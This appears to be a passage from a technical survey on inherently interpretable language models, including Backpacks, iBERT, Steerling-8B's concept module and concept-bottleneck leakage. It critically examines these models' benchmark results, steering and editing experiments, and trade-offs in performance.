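Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complex network could treat the sense vectors as an arbitrary set of axes if there were enough of them. GPT-2 small, the model they set out to match, uses vectors of 768 numbers, and 48 different words are enough to supply 768 sense vectors. The ban on negative weights makes it harder to use the sense vectors as arbitrary axes but doesn't rule it out. Hewitt and colleagues say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and they think no architecture is.

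### What the sense vectors cost

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks and ordinary Transformers in three sizes on about 52 billion tokens of web text. The largest Backpack contains a Transformer with 124 million weights, the size of GPT-2 small, plus about 46 million weights for the senses. The table compares it with the ordinary Transformer with 124 million weights. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use distant context to predict a word, and BLiMP tests grammar.

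| Measure | Transformer, 124 million | Backpack, 170 million |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on new web text (lower is better) | 20.2 | 20.1 |
| Perplexity on Wikitext | 42.2 | 40.9 |
| LAMBADA accuracy (%) | 34.9 | 37.5 |
| BLiMP accuracy (%) | 81.9 | 76.3 |

The Backpack, with 170 million weights, therefore needs 37% more weights than an ordinary Transformer with 124 million to predict web text equally well. This comparison favors the Backpack, because an ordinary Transformer with 170 million weights would probably have done better.

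Backpacks compared less well with Transformers as the models grew. On web text, the smallest Backpack was clearly ahead, with a perplexity of 31.5 against the Transformer's 34.4, but this lead had almost vanished at the largest size. On grammar, the Transformers improved from 77.8% to 81.9% as they grew, while the Backpacks improved only from 75.6% to 76.3%. Hewitt and colleagues could not train larger models and say it is uncertain whether the design will keep up. They also tested it only in English, and they warn that the senses of word fragments are hard to read.

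Using more senses per word improves prediction but leaves more vectors to inspect. In shorter training runs of the middle-sized model, perplexity fell from 38.6 with one sense per word to 26.0 with 16 and 24.1 with 64. A Backpack with 16 senses for each of 50,257 vocabulary items has about 800,000 sense vectors.

### Editing what a word suggests

Because the sense vectors don't depend on context, one edit to a word's vectors applies wherever the word appears. To make "MacBook" suggest HP instead of Apple, Hewitt and colleagues removed the part of each of its sense vectors that pointed towards "Apple" and added a matching amount of "HP". Given an opening about the MacBook, the edited model described HP's computers and strategy.

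This edit worked in the few samples shown in the paper, which gives no success rate. Even after the edit, a mention of the iPhone could still lead the model to Apple, and the Transformer that sets the weights still receives the original embedding of "MacBook".

*Backpack Language Models* measured the effect of an edit to reduce gender stereotypes. For many occupations, such as "nurse" and "CEO", sense 10 favoured the stereotypical pronoun. Bias was measured on short prompts like "My CEO said that" as the probability of the likelier pronoun, "he" or "she", divided by that of the other, so 1 would mean no bias. The Backpack's average was 4.34. Deleting sense 10 from the occupation lowered it to 2.88, and reducing sense 10 by the best amount for each occupation lowered it to 2.16. The ordinary Transformer started at 7.02, and removing a "he minus she" direction from the occupation's embedding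 only lowered it to 6.72. The readable units made this edit easier, although each prompt contained only one occupation and was written so that a pronoun could come next.

### iBERT: sense vectors for text embeddings

*iBERT* (Anand, Alshomary and McKeown, 2025) applies the Backpack formula to a model that reads a whole text in both directions and produces an embedding. The model has eight senses per word and combines the words' vectors into one vector for the text. Most versions keep a contribution from every sense.

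The comparison is well controlled because Anand and colleagues trained iBERT and an ordinary BERT from scratch on the same web text, then trained both to recognise writing style. iBERT has 171.4 million weights to BERT's 149.7 million and runs about 2% slower. The table gives averages over five runs for texts of up to 512 tokens, using a version of iBERT that blends the senses. STEL measures how well the embeddings identify styles, and SoC (style or content) measures how well they separate opposites such as formal and informal writing. PAN measures how well they show whether two texts have the same author, and random guessing would score 50.

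| Training examples | Model | STEL | SoC | PAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs matched by style | BERT | 30.6 | 91.7 | 63.5 |
| Pairs matched by style | iBERT | 38.2 | 92.0 | 59.4 |
| Pairs matched by author | BERT | 27.3 | 28.9 | 61.9 |
| Pairs matched by author | iBERT | 27.1 | 7.4 | 60.9 |

With style labels, iBERT gained 7.6 points on STEL but lost 4.1 on PAN. With author labels, it gained nothing on STEL and its SoC score fell to 7.4%. Anand and colleagues suggest that BERT did better on SoC because it used subject matter as a stand-in for style, which iBERT's separated senses discouraged. That explanation is hard to reconcile with iBERT's score, because they describe SoC as a two-way classification, where guessing would score 50%. iBERT was consistently choosing the wrong option, probably because it grouped texts by subject even more than BERT did.

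Anand and colleagues also deleted senses one at a time. Sense 3 responded most to misspellings and missing capitals. Deleting it reduced the distance between texts with those features and typical texts without them by 66%. Deleting sense 7, which they linked to words like "the" and to expressions of certainty, reduced the corresponding distance by only 7%.

The paper says other styles were barely affected, with an average change of −4.3% for sense 3. But in the same table, the average distance for those styles falls from 0.414 to 0.324, a drop of 22%. Across the eight senses, this drop ranges from 22% to 41%. The figures seem to differ because the paper averages each style's percentage change, so a large percentage increase in one small distance can cancel several decreases. The senses are probably less separate than the paper's average changes suggest.

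### Steerling-8B's concept module

A Backpack's units are labeled after training, whereas Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' eight-billion-weight model, learns many of its units from a list of named concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means it starts with a block of 64 blanks and fills in the ones it is most confident about first, instead of always writing from left to right.

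The concept module sits between the Transformer and the layer that scores words. It divides the Transformer's vector for each position, h, into three parts:

h̄ = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a weighted sum over 33,732 known concepts, which have names. Each concept has a learned vector Kᵢ, and the model estimates the probability kᵢ that the concept is present, so k̂ = Σᵢ kᵢKᵢ. The second part, û, is a similar sum over about 101,000 unknown concepts, which the model learns without labels. The residual is ε = h − k̂ − û.

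As in PRISM, the parts always add up to the original vector during inference, so h̄ equals h and the module doesn't limit what the Transformer can pass on. Editing a concept changes the output only if the residual is held fixed. In the terms used for earlier systems, this is a backbone with two unnamed side channels, û and ε.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (December 2025) described an earlier version of the module in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. It had no residual, so every prediction had to pass through known or unknown concepts. They reported that models with and without the module learned at almost the same rate. But when Madsen and colleagues tested removing the residual from a model with about a billion weights, the model lost so much capability that they kept the residual.

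### How the concepts got their names and labels

Guide Labs built its own list of concepts with a system called Atlas, because existing lists covered only single words or narrow tasks, or came from features found in models that had already been trained. A program split 6.6 million documents into 44 million short passages, and a language model, Mistral-Small, wrote 10 to 15 tags for each passage. A passage about finding rare Pokémon got tags such as "gaming" and "random-generation".

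This produced about 14 million different tags. Madsen and colleagues embedded them with MPNet and used k-means to group them into 80,000 clusters. Mistral-Small rated how well the tags in each cluster fit together. About 17,000 clusters failed, and Mistral-Small wrote a name and a one-sentence description for each of the rest. The researchers then merged near-duplicates to get the final list, 38% of which belongs to science.

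A smaller trained model then labelled the 11 billion passages that Steerling-8B would learn from. Its labels were less relevant on average than the original tags. Another language model rated relevance from 1 to 5, with 2 meaning that a topic is at least minimally present, and the average was 3.62 for the original tags and 2.94 for the smaller model's labels.

People also checked some of the names. Nine annotators saw only the words most typical of a concept's passages and tried to name the concept. They rated the words as forming a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison covering 34 concepts, annotators gave the Atlas names 3.98 out of 5 for fit, names written by other people 3.50, and names of related concepts 2.08 or 2.72. So the names describe the labelled passages reasonably well, but these ratings don't show whether Steerling's units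 respond to the same things, which depends on its training.

### Training the model to use the concepts

The labels apply to whole passages, so they don't tell the model which words express a concept. Training combines the model's estimates for the individual positions:

probability that the passage contains the concept = 1 − Πₜ (1 − kₜ)

If one position has a probability of 0.5, another has 0.2 and the rest have 0, the result is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. A loss then moves this figure towards the label.

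Training also uses three other losses. One rewards correct word prediction, and another trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of h after subtracting the labelled concepts. The third penalises overlap between the known and unknown parts. Early in training, the true labels replace the model's concept estimates. This reduces leakage, because the word-prediction loss can't train those estimates to carry extra information. The share of replaced estimates fell to half during pre-training and to zero during mid-training, a shorter stage that followed.

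The concepts would matter little if the model could put everything in the residual, so Madsen and colleagues removed a random share of it during training, 10% on average at first and 30% in mid-training. When part of the residual is missing, the model predicts better if the concepts carry the information instead. In mid-training they also limited each position to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest unknown ones, so that a person would have fewer to inspect.

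### How much of a prediction the concepts carry

The layer that scores words only multiplies and adds, so each word's score divides exactly into three:

score = k̂ · W + û · W + ε · W

W is the list of weights for that word. The first term is the sum of one contribution per concept. In an invented example, "goal" scores 5.0: 2.0 from a known concept about soccer, 1.0 from a known concept about competitions, 1.4 from unknown concepts and 0.6 from the residual.

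Madsen and colleagues measure the concepts' share by ignoring plus and minus signs. For "goal", the known and unknown concepts together contribute 4.4 of 5.0 points, or 88%. The concepts' share in Steerling-8B averaged 87.6% after mid-training, which leaves about 12% for the residual.

That figure combines known and unknown concepts, so even a high share could come mostly from units that nobody has labelled. Ignoring the signs of the contributions can also make the concepts look more important than they are. If the known concepts added 5 points to a word's score, the unknown ones subtracted 5 and the residual added 1, the concepts would cancel out and the net score would equal the residual's contribution. The measure would still attribute 10 of 11 points, or 91%, to the concepts.

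Madsen and colleagues also had a language model rate how well the name of each known concept matches the words that concept promotes most. The average rating was 3.77 out of 5.

### Steering and what went wrong

To steer the model towards a concept, a program adds the concept's vector to the Transformer's internal vectors in several layers. It scales each concept's vector so that the largest direct effect on any word's score is the same for every concept. If a vector of length 1 would raise the score of the word it most favours by 0.5 points and the target is 5, the program multiplies the vector by 10.

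Suppressing a concept requires an extra step so that the program lowers only the scores of words the concept favours. Simply subtracting a concept about publishing also raised the scores of unrelated words that pointed in the opposite direction, such as "breakpoints". This part of the method acts directly on word scores, much like a word filter.

Steering worked poorly at first. Madsen and colleagues tested 72 concepts and had a language model rate the text from 0 to 2 on both the presence of the concept and quality. They combined the two ratings with a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low.

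| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the concept in the prompt, after pre-training | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pre-training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After pre-training, about a third of the concepts didn't become active at any steering strength. Madsen and colleagues concluded that the model had never encountered an added concept vector and had not learned to respond to one. During mid-training, they injected concepts at labelled words and rewarded the model for activating them and for favouring typical vocabulary. Steering improved, but its combined score only reached about what an ordinary prompt had scored before mid-training.

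They describe three other problems with pre-training. The known and unknown concepts began to overlap in the last third of the run. The training text contained too little mathematics and code, and the training program hid too many words late in the run. As a result, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak. Mid-training raised that score from 29.8% to 46.4%, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 14.0% to 44.4%.

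### The scaling experiments

Madsen and colleagues trained next-word predictors and diffusion models with and without the module to measure how much it hurts performance. They varied the amount of computation and fitted a curve to the best loss at each level. Guide Labs' shorter summary of the work, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), reports that models with the module improve at the same rate as those without it, but their loss stays higher by a small, constant amount.

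Based on the fitted curves, the gap in loss between models with and without concepts should shrink as models grow, which would be better for Guide Labs than a constant gap. For next-word predictors, a thousand times more computation lowers the loss by 34% without concepts and by 38% with them. For diffusion models, it lowers the loss by 31% without concepts and by 39% with them.

But Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper curves to the fixed size of the concept list. The concept module makes up about 89% of a model whose Transformer has ten million weights, but about 4% of Steerling-8B. The smallest models with concepts are therefore unusually weak for their size, and part of the apparent improvement comes from the module taking up a smaller share of larger models.

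The curves predicted that Steerling-8B would reach a loss of 2.61. It reached 2.72, equivalent to a perplexity about 12% higher. Guide Labs describes the forecast as an extrapolation of three orders of magnitude, so the matched pairs stop at about a thousandth of Steerling-8B's computation. The forecast was fairly good over that range, but it shows only that models with concepts improve predictably. Training an eight-billion-weight model without the module on the same text would directly measure how much the module increases the loss.

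Madsen and colleagues also report that, across models, four measures of interpretability improve with more computation, including the concepts' share of the prediction and how well concept vectors match their names. During the big run, however, the match between vectors and names peaked in the first third of pre-training and then declined, although the scaling fits suggest that more text should improve it.

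### Benchmark scores against similar models

Steerling-8B was trained on 1.35 trillion tokens. The table compares it with models of similar size that used more computation. The first average covers seven tests run before instruction tuning, which trains a model to answer requests, and the second covers six tests run after it.

| Model | Computation relative to Steerling | Average before tuning (%) | Average after tuning (%) |
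|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 7B | about 5 | 60.4 | – |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 | 55.4 |

Madsen and colleagues say that Steerling-8B comes within about 10% of these models on average and beats those with comparable budgets. The average is right for the models before tuning, but individual results vary widely. LLaDA is the most comparable model because it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice the computation, yet it scores ten points higher.

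Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 and DeepSeek comes entirely from two mathematics tests. On the other five tests, it averages 61.8%, compared with 64.0% for Llama 2 and 64.3% for DeepSeek. After instruction tuning, it scores 21 points below LLaDA and 22 below Llama 3.

The concept module alone doesn't explain these gaps. The models were trained on different text, and Steerling's masking schedule and the shortage of mathematics and code in its training data lowered its performance. For the same reason, its lead over two older models isn't evidence that the module reduces performance only slightly.

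### The dispute over an interpretability tax

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey from January, says that models designed to be interpretable typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. It cites a single 2024 paper for this and calls for interpretable backbones that could compete with Transformers. In June, Guide Labs published its Steerling results as a challenge to the assumption that interpretability makes models less capable, though Ismail and colleagues had themselves called interpretability a "fixed tax" six months earlier.

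Both sides can be right because they make different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare interpretable models with the best opaque ones, and Steerling-8B does trail most of its peers. Guide Labs compares models that differ only in the concept module, and these perform similarly at small scale. But the Guide Labs comparison leaves out two possible losses in performance. It doesn't measure any loss from using diffusion, which Guide Labs chose partly because training with blanks makes it easier to measure what each input word contributes. It also doesn't measure the loss from removing the residual, which the company's own test found was too large.

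Guide Labs ran the experiments itself and has a commercial interest in the results because it sells this approach. Steerling-8B, with eight billion weights, is also far smaller than the leading models. The company expects the module to make up less than 1% of a model of their size, but a small module can still restrict a large network.

How much performance a model loses also depends on how strict the constraint is. Kerce and Fox (2026) measured this in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, using a model they describe as having 29 million weights. An ordinary Transformer adds the outputs of its attention layers, and of the small networks between them, to the same vectors. The Dual-Stream Transformer keeps the two kinds of output in separate streams, so a researcher can remove either stream and record the effect.

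It can also limit how the attention heads share information. With fully independent heads, each head's content stays in its own channel. A looser version, called Kronecker mixing, gives each pair of heads a single number that sets how much content passes between them. With six heads, this gives a table of 36 numbers that a person can read, compared with about 266,000 numbers in an ordinary layer of the same width.

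| Mixing between heads | Validation loss | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 2.42 | – |
| Kronecker mixing in attention | 2.48 | 2.5% |
| Independent heads in attention only | 2.50 | 3.3% |
| Fully independent | 2.62 | 7.9% |

The strictest version's loss is 0.20 higher, which makes its perplexity about 22% higher, so the gap is larger than "8%" may make it seem. The baseline also has two streams, so this comparison leaves out the effect of splitting them. In a separate experiment with Kronecker mixing, splitting the streams raised the loss from 2.58 to 2.67. If the two increases multiply, the loss would be about 6% above an ordinary Transformer's for the looser version and about 12% above it for the strictest.

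In return, the attention heads that Kerce and Fox made independent became more specialised. One identified the word a pronoun referred to in 48% of cases, compared with 25% to 30% for heads in the unrestricted model. But the heads aren't labelled, so researchers still have to work out what each one does. Kerce and Fox trained the models on teaching materials for schoolchildren, which probably made the structure easier to learn, and they warn that the drawbacks may be greater with larger models and more varied text.

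## Tests of whether the readable part is used and whether it transfers

A model with a readable part may be as accurate as an opaque one because that part works well, or because the model hardly uses it. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases. Researchers have tried to distinguish them by giving bypasses false knowledge, checking what else a backbone's units contain, and editing concepts in models that also have an unnamed channel. There is much less evidence on whether the readable part helps with unfamiliar text.

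### Replacing true facts with random ones

If a bypass helps because of the facts it adds, replacing them with unrelated facts should remove the benefit. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, ran this test on five systems that add facts from a knowledge graph to BERT or a similar model. Each system finds the names in a sentence, looks them up in the graph and passes the result to the language model. K-BERT inserts the facts into the text. ERNIE (an English system, not the Chinese model of the same name), LUKE, KnowBert and the biomedical KeBioLM use vectors that represent the entities. All five are bypasses, because the language model could still predict without the facts.

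Fu and colleagues fine-tuned and tested each system with the correct facts, then did the same with facts drawn at random from the knowledge base. For three of the systems, they also tried random numbers in place of facts. They ran each version five times. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy for KnowBert and F1 for the others. The scores for the plain models come from earlier papers.

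| System and task | Plain model | Correct facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-BERT, medical terms | 92.5 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 93.8 |
| K-BERT, financial terms | 86.1 | 87.5 | 87.4 | 87.2 |
| ERNIE, entity types | 73.6 | 75.3 | 75.4 | 75.1 |
| LUKE, question answering | 90.9 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 92.3 |
| KeBioLM, disease names | 84.7 | 88.0 | 88.6 | – |
| KnowBert, word meanings | – | 69.5 | 69.3 | – |

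Correct facts did better than random facts in six of the 14 comparisons, worse in seven, and the same in one. The difference was always less than a point. On medical terms, K-BERT gained 1.5 points over plain BERT with correct facts and 1.4 points with random ones, so almost none of the gain depended on the facts being correct.

Fu and colleagues conclude that the models treat the added facts much like noise. They suggest that noise can still help in the way data augmentation does, where training on slightly altered copies of a text makes a model less dependent on its exact wording. For ERNIE and LUKE, part of the advantage over the plain model could also come from what they learned about entities during pre-training, because Fu and colleagues randomised only the facts added during fine-tuning and testing. LUKE also builds on RoBERTa, so comparing it with BERT overstates its advantage.

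The experiment shows that these facts weren't useful, but not that the models ignored them. A model fine-tuned on correct facts might rely on them heavily and still be no more accurate than one that learned to disregard random facts. Testing whether a model uses the facts would require training it on correct ones and swapping in random ones only for the test. AxBERT's editing experiment was closer to that. Changing the association table after training switched off most of the targeted corrections, so AxBERT does use its table.

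Fu and colleagues blame the size and complexity of the knowledge. When they attached more facts to each name, the difference between correct and random facts generally shrank. To fix this, they add a single short description built from WordNet. WordNet has about 117,000 concepts, while Wikidata, the source of the longer facts, has more than 80 million entities. A sentence about Grumpy Cat, for example, gets the note "Grumpy Cat cat animal".

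On FewRel, a test of identifying how two entities in a sentence are related, BERT scored 87.3 with the correct descriptions, 83.4 with random ones and 84.9 with none. The correct descriptions therefore added 2.4 points, and the rest of the gap between correct and random arose because the random descriptions lowered the score. On TACRED, a similar test, the scores were 66.5, 61.0 and 66.0, so the correct descriptions helped very little. The runs with random descriptions also varied by almost nine points. On entity types, the difference between correct and random descriptions was only 0.4 points.

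The remedy also helps interpretability, because a person can check one short description per name more easily than a long list of facts. Fu and colleagues also tested the remedy on ChatGPT with some TACRED examples. Accuracy was 88% without added facts, 88% with the full set of facts from Wikidata, and 92% with the short descriptions.

The study covers knowledge added during fine-tuning, mostly to BERT and RoBERTa. Fu and colleagues accept that adding knowledge during pre-training has had some success. No direct replication appears to have been published, but later work has used similar controls with larger models.

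*The Compressive Knowledge Graph Hypothesis* (2026) gave language models a knowledge graph to help them generate scientific hypotheses, then replaced it with a random graph or one with shuffled links. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.29 and 0.26 higher on two measures with the real graph than with the random one, but no differently on a third. Mistral 7B did no better with the real graph on any of five measures, and scored 0.07 to 0.09 lower with it than with the shuffled one. Llama 3.1 70B was in between, with a barely significant gain of 0.03 on one measure. The same knowledge can therefore matter to one model and not to another, so a control on BERT can't show whether newer models use the knowledge they are given.

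The content of the knowledge mattered more in *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (2025). Models answered science questions with relevant knowledge in the prompt, written either by themselves or by the stronger DeepSeek-R1. Performance was at least 20% higher with DeepSeek-R1's knowledge than with the model's own or with none. DeepSeek-R1's text may have included hints about how to solve the problem as well as facts. In a non-language task, *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) found that shuffling a knowledge graph removed its benefit to an agent learning by trial and error in a simple grid world.

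### What a concept unit carries besides its concept

A strict backbone predicts only from its readable units, so it has to use them, but those units may carry information beyond the concepts they are named after. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that nothing in the usual training method prevents this. Training rewards a unit for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise it for carrying other information. In the extreme case, a single unit could encode the whole input and still predict its concept.

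Suppose a restaurant model treats any value above zero as "slow service". It could give 2.0 to a slow, cheap restaurant and 2.4 to a slow, expensive one. Both values predict the concept correctly, so the concept loss does little to bring them together. If price helps predict the customer's verdict, keeping the values apart can reduce the label loss.

Almudévar and colleagues add an information bottleneck, a penalty on everything a unit reveals about the input beyond its concept. Their "minimal" concept bottleneck gives each unit a fixed target that depends only on the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. Apart from constant factors, training minimises

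label error + β × concept error + γ × Σⱼ (zⱼ − targetⱼ)²

where zⱼ is the value of unit j. In the restaurant example, the penalty moves both 2.0 and 2.4 towards 3, which removes the information about price. The encoder also adds random noise to each unit with a standard deviation of 1. A difference of 0.4 is then hard to detect, so the classifier gains little from small leaks. Raising γ makes the bottleneck stricter.

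To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some properties of the input out of the list of concepts. They trained one small network to guess an omitted property from the true concept labels, and another to guess it from both the labels and the units. Leakage is the extra uncertainty that the units remove, as a share of the property's total uncertainty. For example, if a property has 2 bits of uncertainty, the labels remove none of it, and adding the units reduces it to 1.5 bits, leakage is 25%.

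The experiments used five image datasets. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, which show simple objects, the model had to name an object's shape from concepts describing its other properties. CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects, CUB shows birds, and AwA2 shows animals. The table compares an ordinary bottleneck with the mildest and strictest versions of the minimal bottleneck. All figures are percentages.

| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, mild | Leakage, strict | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, mild | Accuracy, strict |
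|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 92.7 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 90.6 | 88.7 |

The first two rows support the argument well. A bottleneck design from Havasi and colleagues, which passes on only yes-or-no concept predictions, identified the shape correctly just 24.2% of the time on MPI3D and 29.7% on Shapes3D. That is roughly the accuracy the concepts alone allow, so the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy must come mostly from information that its units were not supposed to carry. Anyone who judged the ordinary bottleneck by accuracy alone would wrongly conclude that restricting a model to readable concepts does not make it less accurate.

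Units also carried information the task didn't need. In Shapes3D, an ordinary bottleneck's units removed 20.6% of the uncertainty about orientation, which doesn't help to identify the shape. All three versions of the minimal bottleneck reduced that figure to zero.

The remedy worked less well on the more realistic images. The strict version removed only about a twentieth of the leakage on CIFAR-10 and about a third on CUB, and it was 2.4 to 4.1 points less accurate than the ordinary bottleneck. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage is hard to remove completely when images vary a lot. They argue that the lost accuracy shouldn't count against the method, because the model still recognises the concepts almost as well and has only stopped using information outside the named concepts. This is fair if the purpose is to explain predictions, but a user who needs correct predictions still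 loses accuracy and would do better to add the missing concepts.

The leakage measure can also miss the information that matters most. With the mild setting on Shapes3D, measured leakage fell to 2.5%, but the measure covered only the colours of the floor and wall. The model still named every shape correctly, so its units must still have carried the shape.

Concept embeddings, which LICEM uses for text, leaked even more in some of these tests. They removed 43.2% of the uncertainty about the withheld properties on MPI3D and 27.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 35.0% and 19.8% for a network with no concepts. Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga, who led the work that introduced concept embeddings, seems to accept this criticism, since he co-authored a paper that makes a similar point. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that concept embeddings let information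 past the concepts.

Leakage also makes corrections less reliable. To mark a concept as present in an ordinary bottleneck, a program usually sets the concept's unit to the 95th percentile of its normal values. This overwrites the leaked information along with the concept. The classifier had learned to use both, so its error can rise as a person corrects more concepts. In a minimal bottleneck, the program sets the unit to 3, the value the classifier normally receives when the concept is present. The mild and medium versions responded best to corrections overall, but the designs hardly differed on AwA2, where little leaked in any of them.

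All these experiments used images, so the size of the effect in language models is unknown. The remedy would also need reliable concept labels, and CB-LLM's corrected concept scores partly encode a review's overall rating. An information bottleneck trained on those scores would make the units match them more closely, and so preserve the rating information.

### Editing concepts in models with a residual

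Almudévar and colleagues propose adding an unnamed unit for information that the task needs and the concepts lack. The named units could then represent only their concepts, but the new unit would be a side channel like those in CB-LLM and Steerling, with the same risk that changing a concept has little effect on the model's output.

Barbiero and colleagues propose a general theory of what makes a model interpretable. They require that the model's concepts rank examples in the same order as the user would, that the output depend on the input only through the concepts, and that the formula connecting the concepts to the output be simple enough for the user to follow. A residual breaks the second requirement. They use gradients to measure how badly it does so. A gradient lists how much a quantity changes for a small change in each input number.

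Suppose the input consists of three numbers and the two concepts are simply the first two. An output that adds up all three numbers has the gradient (1, 1, 1). Two-thirds of its squared length lies in directions that also change the concepts, so the violation is

1 − 2/3 = 1/3

An output that used only the first two numbers would score 0, and one that used only the third would score 1.

Barbiero and colleagues applied this test to Qwen2.5's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out alongside its answer. The violation was above 0.8, which suggests the written reasoning had little connection to how the model computed its prediction. For Steerling-8B, the violation fell below 0.1 once they included the 500 or so most active named concepts, about 1.5% of the list. Keeping only 16 concepts made the prediction depend on exactly those 16, but also made the prediction worse.

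The result for Steerling-8B is weaker evidence than it appears. Barbiero and colleagues left its roughly 101,000 unnamed concepts out of the analysis. A low violation also means only that someone could predict small changes in the output from changes in the concept scores, not that the model computes its output that way. Steerling's named concepts, unnamed concepts and residual all come from the same vector, so they can all respond to the same changes in the input even if the unnamed parts contribute most to the output.

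Changing a concept and recording the effect on the output tests this more directly. Barbiero and colleagues did so with four small language models, which they trained on text based on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, with 623 concepts. They compared these models with an ordinary language model built on the same Transformer. The four differ in how they combine concepts with a residual:

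- The concept bottleneck model (CBM) has no residual and predicts the next word from the concepts alone.
- The concept residual model (CRM) adds an unnamed residual to help with the prediction.
- ICRM also has a residual, but isolates the concept-based predictor from it.
- The Steerling copy adds up named concepts, unnamed concepts and whatever remains of the Transformer's vector.

Isolation is meant to keep the concept-based predictor as it would be without the residual. For example, suppose a story mentions a pet, and the score for "dog" as the next word should be 3. If the concepts and the residual train together freely, the "pet" concept might supply 0.5 and the residual 2.5. The prediction is right, but switching off "pet" lowers the score only to 2.5. With isolation, the concept has to contribute as much as it can without the residual. It might supply 2 and the residual 1, so switching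 off "pet" would lower the score to 1.

Isolation isn't enough if the residual can change when a concept is edited. A residual that rose from 1 to 3 when someone switched off "pet" would cancel the edit completely. Barbiero and colleagues therefore add a second condition, consistency, which requires the full model to keep the useful properties of its readable part. In this experiment, the property was that changes to concepts still take effect. They note that an earlier image model, the post-hoc concept bottleneck of Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), also isolated its residual, but say researchers have explored consistency very little.

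According to Barbiero and colleagues, a model built on these principles can be interpretable and predict as well as an equivalent opaque one. They conclude that the trade-off between interpretability and predictive performance comes from poor model design. Interventions had the weakest effect in the Steerling copy.

Steerling's formula helps explain the weak effect. As with PRISM, an edit can change the output only if the program holds the residual fixed. Even then, the unnamed parts contain evidence from the original text. In the story about the pet, they can still favour "dog" after the named concept is removed. Guide Labs describes the residual as a small correction term, but the formula doesn't limit its size.

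A forum post about the release of *Steerling-8B* had raised a related objection, that training a model's internal activations to match labelled concepts could make the model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The small experiment gives this objection some support, although it found a weak effect rather than no effect.

Guide Labs published its case for Steerling before the comparison, so it doesn't address the results. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, reported that users can add, remove and combine concepts in Steerling-8B without retraining it or changing the prompt. But the steering method that Madsen and colleagues later described adds the concept's vector in several layers of the Transformer, so every part of the concept module, including the unnamed parts, receives a changed vector. Good steering results therefore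 don't show that editing a named concept inside the module would be enough.

The comparison has its own limitations. Barbiero and colleagues, who propose ICRM, also built the version of Steerling it was compared with. Their copy has 6.07 million weights, while the real model has eight billion. All the models had the same short training run, and its settings imply that each processed about 82 million tokens. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) gives 1.35 trillion for the full model. If the small copy skipped the mid-training that made Steerling-8B respond better to steering, it had a problem that Guide Labs had already reduced.

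ICRM's accuracy should be interpreted with similar caution. The model has 6.02 million weights, 43% more than the ordinary language model's 4.21 million, although these counts include some weights that training doesn't change. It also has 623 concepts, while the Transformer's vectors contain 128 numbers each. As with W2CSpace's distances, that many scores could be enough to reconstruct the whole vector unless training prevents it. A model could then predict well from its "concepts" and respond to edits even if its units carried a lot of information that the concept names don't describe. Combining the intervention test with Almudévar and colleagues' leakage test would help rule this out.

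### Transfer to other kinds of text

Wang and Xie claimed that bypasses generalise poorly because the added knowledge can't decisively change the opaque network. The random-knowledge experiments partly support the premise, since several networks did just as well with random facts. But they don't support the conclusion, because a network that ignores its bypass should transfer about as well as it would without one.

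The best evidence that bypasses help on unfamiliar text is still Sachan and colleagues' grammar experiment, in which the added knowledge helped more on a different domain than on familiar data. Fu and colleagues' results suggest repeating that experiment with shuffled grammar as an obvious follow-up. If random structures helped as much, the gain would come from a general training effect, not from knowledge of grammar.

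Added knowledge can also do harm when it fits the task badly. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested language models on problems about networks, such as those that call for a standard algorithm, with and without relevant entries from a knowledge base. The entries helped most when a problem was stated explicitly and close to a standard one, and less reliably when the model had to infer the type of problem from an everyday description. When models solved problems by writing programs, an entry about the wrong method could lead them to build the program around that method.

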